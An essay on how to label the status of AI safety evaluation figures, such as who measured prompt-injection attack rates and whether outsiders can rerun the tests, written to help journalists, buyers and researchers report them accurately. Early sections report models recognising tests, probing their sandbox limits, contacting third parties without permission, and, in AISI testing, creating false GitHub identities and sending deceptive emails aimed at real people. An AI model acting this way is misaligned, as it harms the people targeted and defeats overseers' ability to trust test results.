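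Except where it says otherwise, Anthropic used different tools, prompts and detailed scenarios in its alignment tests than in training, so the model is less likely to have simply learned the right answers. But a company that keeps adjusting a model until its investigators find nothing serious has still selected a model whose serious problems, if it has any, those investigators can't detect.

More information about the problems Anthropic found and fixed would help readers see whether new tests kept finding new ones, which would suggest that more remained. Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to compare a draft of the alignment chapter with internal discussions. The model wrote that the draft was fair but did not describe every issue Anthropic had dealt with during development. Anthropic thought this review was slightly too positive.

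The evidence is mixed on whether Mythos 5 was hiding bad behaviour during tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs that the model recognised a test, its behaviour did not change dramatically. But AISI found that Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time when asked to tell real transcripts from imitations. AISI therefore could not be confident that good results in its tests reflected how the model would behave in real use.

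The incident that led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations partly tested the card. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 actions aimed at compromising real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had given them open internet access and turned off some safety filters. Its researchers traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours.

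The summary in Anthropic's card gave little warning of this, but the detailed results gave some. They showed that Mythos 5 contacted third parties without permission noticeably more than Mythos Preview did, although about as much as Opus 4.8. They also described cases of the model testing the limits of its restricted environment for no good reason. AISI's count shows that a model with a broadly reassuring card can still misbehave seriously in a setting the developer didn't test. It doesn't show that Anthropic's figures were wrong, because it isn't a rate and the conditions were different. Anthropic has since acknowledged that reliably finding the most concerning behaviour before release "remains challenging".

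It is more useful to ask about each figure, rather than the card as a whole, whether it would look different if the model were less safe. The browser attack rate would probably look different if the model were easier to hijack, since the same test gave much worse results for Sonnet 4.6. A general statement that misalignment is low is harder to assess, unless the developer explains what results would have changed that conclusion.

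### How much confidence a decision needs

A reader needs more confidence in a figure when being wrong about it would do more harm. If wrongly trusting a reassuring figure would do nine times as much harm as rightly trusting it would do good, the reader needs to be at least 90% sure the figure is right. If it would do 99 times as much harm, the reader needs to be at least 99% sure.

In the worked example, one pass from the developer raised the reader's confidence to only 61%. Ten such passes would raise it to 99% only if they were independent, and tests by the same developer often share methods and blind spots. Even a pass from an outsider left the reader at 82%, which is too low for a decision where a mistake would be disastrous.

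Acting on bad news usually requires much less confidence, because precautions tend to be a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. A company building a support service for people in distress should add protective instructions, as Anthropic recommends, and test them, without waiting for someone to reproduce the 54% figure for self-harm conversations. If that figure turns out to be too low, the company will have lost some time.

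These rules are a starting point:

| Decision | A reassuring figure from the developer alone | An adverse figure from the developer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse, with little harm if wrong, such as trying a model for drafting text | Is enough | Justifies a simple precaution |
| Could cause real but limited harm, such as letting an agent read company email | Justifies a small trial and the buyer's own tests | Justifies restricting access |
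| Could cause severe or permanent harm, such as releasing a model that might help with weapons | Is not enough | Justifies a pause while someone checks |

Even when an unchecked figure is adverse, an expensive or permanent precaution needs better evidence than a temporary one. A company's adverse figure about a competitor deserves as much suspicion as a reassuring figure about its own product.

For the most serious decisions, someone outside the company needs to have seen the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose such a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. If releasing the evidence would be dangerous, authors would show it to reviewers in confidence. If they couldn't do that either, they could still describe the result, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release. The rule would work equally well for system cards.

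## How to state a figure's status where it is used

A status statement says who measured a figure, with what set-up, and whether anyone else has checked it. It belongs in the same sentence, table cell or chart label as the figure, because people who copy numbers from reports into headlines, slides and memos rarely copy the footnotes.

The Decoder's article on Claude Opus 5 shows how easily a condition can get lost. The headline suggests that the model may have solved browser-based prompt injection, and the first paragraph gives an attack success rate of 0% across 129 scenarios. The second paragraph explains that the 0% holds only with Auto Mode on, which scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. Without it, the rate was 3.7%, worse than the 0.93% for another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5. The article is accurate, but anyone who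 copies only its first paragraph will credit the model with a result that also depended on two layers of software around it.

### What accounting suggests about footnotes

Nobody seems to have measured how often readers of system cards miss the footnotes. The closest evidence comes from accounting, where companies report some amounts in their main statements and others only in the notes. Ahmed, Kilic and Lobo studied derivatives held by US banks in *Does Recognition versus Disclosure Matter?* (2006). Banks' share prices reflected the value of derivatives on the balance sheet, but had no statistically significant relationship with the value of those reported only in the notes. After a new accounting standard moved derivatives from the notes to the balance sheet, the relationship became significant for banks that had previously reported them only in the notes.

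This evidence is indirect. Investors may have ignored the notes because they thought companies prepared them less carefully, rather than because they overlooked them. Still, these readers had money at stake, and the position of a number evidently affected how much they used it.

Under Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, a US securities rule, a company that includes an earnings measure of its own design in an official filing must give the closest standard measure equal or greater prominence and show how the two differ. In their guidance, Securities and Exchange Commission staff object to putting the company's own measure first or in larger type. Companies also print "unaudited" at the top of most quarterly accounts, so it is hard to copy a page without the label.

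*EvalCards* proposes, for similar reasons, evaluation summaries that are "hard to miss". But even a prominent summary is lost when somebody copies a single number out of it, so the number needs a few words beside it that state its status.

### The parts of a status statement

A status statement has five parts: the measurer, the quantity, the set-up, the date and model version, and the outside check.

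The measurer is whoever ran the test, and vague adjectives often leave that unclear. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls a prompt-injection benchmark "external". The word shows that somebody else built the benchmark, but not who ran it on the new model. "Anthropic ran Gray Swan's test" and "Gray Swan ran its own test" are both short and make this clear. If the two worked together, the writer should say so. The database behind Evaluation Cards has a separate "collaborative" label for such results.

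A figure should be stated with its unit. "6.5%" could be a share of attempts, scenarios or users, which would each mean something different to a buyer. Benchmark names can also be too broad. Reuel and colleagues trace a GPT-5 score on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on MATH-500, only one of the benchmarks in the MATH family.

Writers can't fit the whole set-up into a sentence, so they have to choose which details to include. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, another essay from The AI Research Center, proposes a deletion test, in which a detail must stay if removing it could lead a reasonable reader to a different conclusion.

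The success rate of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the test conditions. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the model in a restricted coding environment failed 200 times out of 200, without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A writer could quote either 0% or 78.6% as the model's attack success rate, and both would come from Anthropic's system card. A sentence that quotes this kind of result therefore has to include the type of use, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. The temperature setting can usually go in a note.

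The model's name and the date of the result matter because results go out of date quickly. After the June card with the 6.5% figure, Anthropic published prompt-injection results for Opus 5 in July and for two more releases in September. *The Missing Metadata* recommends deciding in advance what would make a claim stale, such as a new model version, a changed system prompt or a serious incident. An organisation could add a review date to each figure it keeps in a standing document, such as a list of approved software.

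### Four ways to say that nobody has checked

Writers tend to treat several phrases about the outside check as interchangeable, although they make different claims.

| Wording | What the writer is claiming | What the writer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| "Not reproduced" | Nobody outside the developer has rerun the test and got the same result | That no such rerun exists, which few writers can know |
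| "Cannot be reproduced by outsiders" | Outsiders lack something they need for a rerun | What is missing, such as the prompts, the harness or the model version |
| "No reproduction found as of 5 December 2026" | The writer searched and found none | Where the writer looked, and when |
| "Reproduction failed" | Somebody ran the same test with the same set-up and got a different result | That the set-ups matched and chance doesn't explain the gap |

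"Not reproduced" is the most common wording and usually the worst. It overstates what is known, because someone may have rerun the evaluation without publishing the result. Many readers will also take it to mean that somebody tried to reproduce the figure and failed.

For most private safety tests, "cannot be reproduced by outsiders" is more accurate, and the writer can establish this by reading the card. For example, outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's 94.67% for harmless responses because they don't have the test's prompts or grader. The description stops being true if the developer releases the test or lets an outside evaluator run it.

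For a figure from a public benchmark, which anyone could have tried to reproduce, writers should say that they found no reproduction in the places they searched, and give the date of the search. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists*, a guide to the database, suggests writing that there are no independent results "in the corpus". This is better than writing that no independent results exist, because the database leaves out many tests.

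"Reproduction failed" is a serious claim and is rarely justified. It would be wrong for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, because Epoch AI tested a different version of the model on an updated set of problems. A writer can report the conflicting result without assigning blame by saying "Epoch AI later got about 10% from the released version". If an outsider did something other than rerun the test, the writer should say what it did, as in "METR reviewed Anthropic's argument but did not rerun its tests".

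### Templates for prose, tables and second-hand figures

In prose, one sentence can usually hold all five parts:

> *Measurer* reported in *month and year* that *model and version* scored *quantity* with *set-up*; *outside check*.

A table that mixes figures from several sources needs one column for who measured each figure and another for any outside check of it. Full words are better than symbols or colours, which need a key that people may leave out when they copy the table.

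| Result | Figure | Measured by | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, hidden instructions in the browser, June 2026 safeguards on | 6.5% of attempts succeeded | Anthropic (developer) | Outsiders can't rerun the test |
| GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | OpenAI (developer) | Epoch AI got 84.5%; chance could explain the gap |
| o3, December 2024 preview, on FrontierMath | Over 25% | OpenAI (developer) | Epoch AI got about 10% from the released version |

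If every figure in a table has the same status, the title can state it once: "Attack success rates measured by Anthropic; outsiders can't rerun these tests". In a chart, the status should appear inside the image, preferably next to each bar, because people share screenshots without the caption. Any difference in set-up should appear there too. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 comparison would have misled far fewer people if the harness had been named beside each score.

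Writers should read the original card whenever they can. If they can't, they should name both who measured the figure and the source they read, as in "Without Auto Mode, Anthropic measured a 3.7% attack success rate for Opus 5, according to The Decoder". Writing "The Decoder found" would credit the developer's measurement to a journalist. Leaving out The Decoder would imply that the writer had seen the card.

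Willison (2026), a blog post, handles a second-hand claim well. It quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and includes Cherny's pointer to page 73 of the system card, so readers can see that the speaker works for the developer and where to check his claim.

### Labels already in use

METR states the status of its findings at the top of its reports. Its October review of Anthropic's risk report opens with a note in which Jurkovic and colleagues say they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. A second note covers Anthropic's right to veto or redact the review and what Anthropic did with that right. A reader who sees only the first screen will still learn how limited the check was.

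METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models needed a longer note, because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR acknowledges that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. *The Missing Metadata* similarly recommends telling readers that confidential evidence exists, why access is limited, who may review it and which parts of the claim depend on it.

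The value of a reassuring note about redactions depends on the rule for deciding what it mentions. In its spring 2026 assessment of four companies, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it calls a subjective judgement. The companies removed a number of interesting supporting details that the notes don't mention. Any of the companies could also have left the exercise without the public being told. METR deserves credit for disclosing these terms, and anyone quoting "no important redactions" should add that METR decided what was important.

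METR's November estimate also shows why "third-party" is an incomplete status. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing information and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. A fair status statement would be "METR estimated this from internal Anthropic data, most of which it could not publish."

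Epoch AI's benchmark database is a good example to follow for tables. It keeps results from Epoch's own runs in a separate file from results collected elsewhere, and the file of collected results has "Source" and "Source link" columns. For most of Epoch's own runs, readers can also open a log of the model's answers and how each was scored. For collected results, Epoch relies on each leaderboard's creators to verify submissions. The "Source" column therefore shows where Epoch got a number, but readers have to follow the link to find out who measured it and whether anyone checked it.

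Evaluation Cards, a system by Reuel and colleagues, labels results as first-party or third-party. It gives researchers a list of missing settings and gives other readers the same information in sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed all wanted clear takeaways because they have little time for technical details. The system gives no grades and sets no pass mark, so a missing detail doesn't look like a verdict on the developer. One weakness is that the first-party and third-party labels rely on submitters to report their own relationship to the developer.

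The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* calls a company's safety score "a claim, not an audited fact", which is a sensible default. But both this guide and the one for journalists go too far in treating an undisclosed detail as a claim the developer chose not to make, since some omissions are oversights. The journalists' guide has a safer rule for blanks, which is to write "no evaluation was reported" rather than treat the blank as a zero.

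### One figure in three documents

The 6.5% attack success rate for Claude Mythos 5 needs different wording in different documents, because the readers have different decisions to make.

A careless news report might say:

> Malicious web pages hijack Claude Mythos 5 just 6.5% of the time.

The sentence doesn't name a measurer, so the number looks like an established fact. "Of the time" suggests that it describes ordinary browsing, when it comes from deliberate attacks in a test. The word "just" is also unjustified, because Opus 4.8 had a rate of 0.5% with equivalent safeguards. A better version is:

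> Anthropic reported in June 2026 that hidden instructions on web pages took control of its Claude Mythos 5 model in 6.5% of attempts with safeguards on, in its own test, which outsiders can't rerun.

If that is too long for a headline, "Hidden web instructions beat Claude Mythos 5 in 6.5% of attempts, Anthropic says" at least shows who measured the rate.

A procurement memo can do more damage, because somebody may act on it directly. A poor one might say:

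> Claude's safeguards block 93.5% of prompt-injection attacks, so its browser agent meets our security requirement.

Subtracting 6.5% from 100% gives the share of attacks that failed, but the safeguards can't take credit for all of those failures. With safeguards off, about 70% of attacks failed anyway. The memo also leaves out the model version, and it doesn't mention that an attacker may try more than once. A buyer would learn more from this:

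> In June 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers with up to ten attempts succeeded at least once against Claude Mythos 5 in 25 of 129 browser scenarios, with the safeguards then in use. Outsiders can't rerun this test. We would be buying a newer model, so we should ask Anthropic for the current figure and run our own trial before giving the agent access to company email.

The better memo turns the status into an action, which is more useful to a manager than a warning that the figure is "unverified".

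Researchers need enough detail to judge whether they can compare the figure with their own results. They would get very little from this:

> Claude Mythos 5 is robust to prompt injection (ASR = 6.5%).

"Robust" is the author's conclusion, but the abbreviation and the decimal place make it look like part of the measurement. A paper could say instead:

> Anthropic reports a 6.5% attack success rate for Claude Mythos 5 in an internal browser test. The figure is for the model with thinking on and deployed safeguards active, with up to ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The system card is inconsistent about whether the denominator includes injections the model never viewed. We could not try to reproduce the result because Anthropic has not published the attacks or the harness.

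The reference should then identify the edition and section of the card. If the authors also looked for outside tests of the same claim, they should say when and where.

### How labels stop working

A true status statement can still fail, most often because it is repeated too much. If each of 40 figures carries the phrase "self-reported and not independently verified", readers will stop noticing it, even at the figure where it matters most. The name of whoever measured the figure is worth repeating each time because it takes only a word or two. The full statement can appear at the first mention and wherever somebody might copy the number alone, such as in a headline, abstract, table or slide. After that, writers should point out exceptions, such as the one figure in a table that an outsider measured.

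"Reportedly" is a poor substitute for naming the source, because it suggests doubt but leaves unclear what is in doubt. Anyone can check the June card to see that Anthropic published the 6.5%. The open question is whether another party would get the same result. "Reportedly" is useful when it is unclear whether a company gave the figure at all, as with a leaked number, but the writer should still name the outlet that reported it.

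A figure can seem better supported than it is when other people repeat it. ThreatCluster's *Claude Opus 5 Achieves 2% Success Rate Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* repeats a result from Anthropic's system card. According to the article, Gray Swan's benchmark "validated" the results and confirmed the model's resilience. But the 2% is the score on that benchmark, so the benchmark can't also be a second check. The title and first bullet point also omit that the attacker had 15 attempts. A later writer who found the system card, The Decoder's article and ThreatCluster's summary could easily think three sources agreed, when all three report the same measurement.

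The remedy is to trace each mention to whoever ran the test and count the tests. Agreement from an interested party doesn't add to the count. White's letter says Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but METR based them on Anthropic's data. Writing "METR and Anthropic both found" would make one estimate look like two.

*The Missing Metadata* points out that when a claim is reported without its method, readers have to trust the reputation of whoever published it. Each person who repeats the claim can then add their own reputation to it without adding any evidence.

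### Citing a card that has changed

Developers revise their system cards, so a reference to "the Claude Opus 4.6 system card" may point to a different text from the one the writer read. Anthropic began correcting that card on 6 February 2026, the day after releasing it. On 10 February it made a minor change to the score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. The same update changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match the wording in an earlier card. Someone quoting the first version would attribute a broader promise to Anthropic than the one now in the card.

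Anthropic's site hosts a copy of the card without the changelog at a different address, so two people can each follow a genuine link and find different text.

Sometimes a correction changes what a score means. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" for one test. The changelog for that date lists no change to the result, but anyone who had cited it as what the model could do with a million tokens had described the wrong set-up.

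The correction to the card for Claude Opus 4.5 was more serious. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, with a chart of scores that the ARC Foundation had reported for a semi-private set. Anthropic also corrected its statement that it had trained the model only on the public training set, when it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The original scores therefore came from a test set that had been used in preparing the training data. Anyone who had copied one needed to update the number, the test set, who measured it and the warning about contamination.

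A reference to a card should give the edition date and section number, as in "Anthropic, *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6*, edition of 10 February 2026, section 2.19.2". Section numbers are safer than page numbers because additions can move the pages. The November update to the Opus 4.5 card, for instance, added a section on page 34. Saving a copy is also worthwhile, since not every developer keeps a changelog or leaves old editions online.

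Citing a database requires the same care. Reuel and colleagues report 101,843 results in their paper's abstract and 101,955 in its body. The EvalEval Coalition asks writers to cite the dated snapshot they used.

If a card changes after publication, a writer who has cited it should correct the figure, state the old and new values, and say whether the change affects the conclusion. METR (2026) set a good example on a larger scale by writing separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, each with an appendix explaining how the two differ. METR also promised to update its review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

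### Do these labels accuse developers of bad faith?

Writers can best keep "measured by Anthropic; outsiders can't rerun the test" from sounding like an accusation by applying the same rule to everyone. They should also say who measured outside evaluators' figures and a developer's unfavorable results. If they attach the label only to companies they distrust or results they dislike, a developer could fairly object. "Unaudited" is a useful precedent because investors see it on the quarterly accounts of almost every large company and don't take it as a sign of fraud.

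The verb in "Anthropic claims" often suggests disbelief, whereas "reported" and "measured" are neutral. A writer should also replace adjectives such as "unverified" with the fact behind them, such as "outsiders don't have the prompts", because a developer can confirm, dispute or fix that.

Even when the label is neutral, some readers will dismiss any figure that a developer measured itself, including one that makes the developer look bad. A careful private test may also get a worse-sounding label than a careless public one. A writer can reduce these problems by briefly explaining why the figure deserves some credit, for example that the same test produced much worse results for another of the company's models.

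It is also fair to complain about clutter. The better news sentence about Mythos 5 has 34 words to the careless one's 12, but the extra words prevent mistakes about who ran the test, which model it covered and whether the safeguards were on. Where space is very short, a writer can move the outside check to the next sentence and keep only the most important condition of the set-up. The measurer's name should be the last thing to go, because a reader can at least use it to find the original card.
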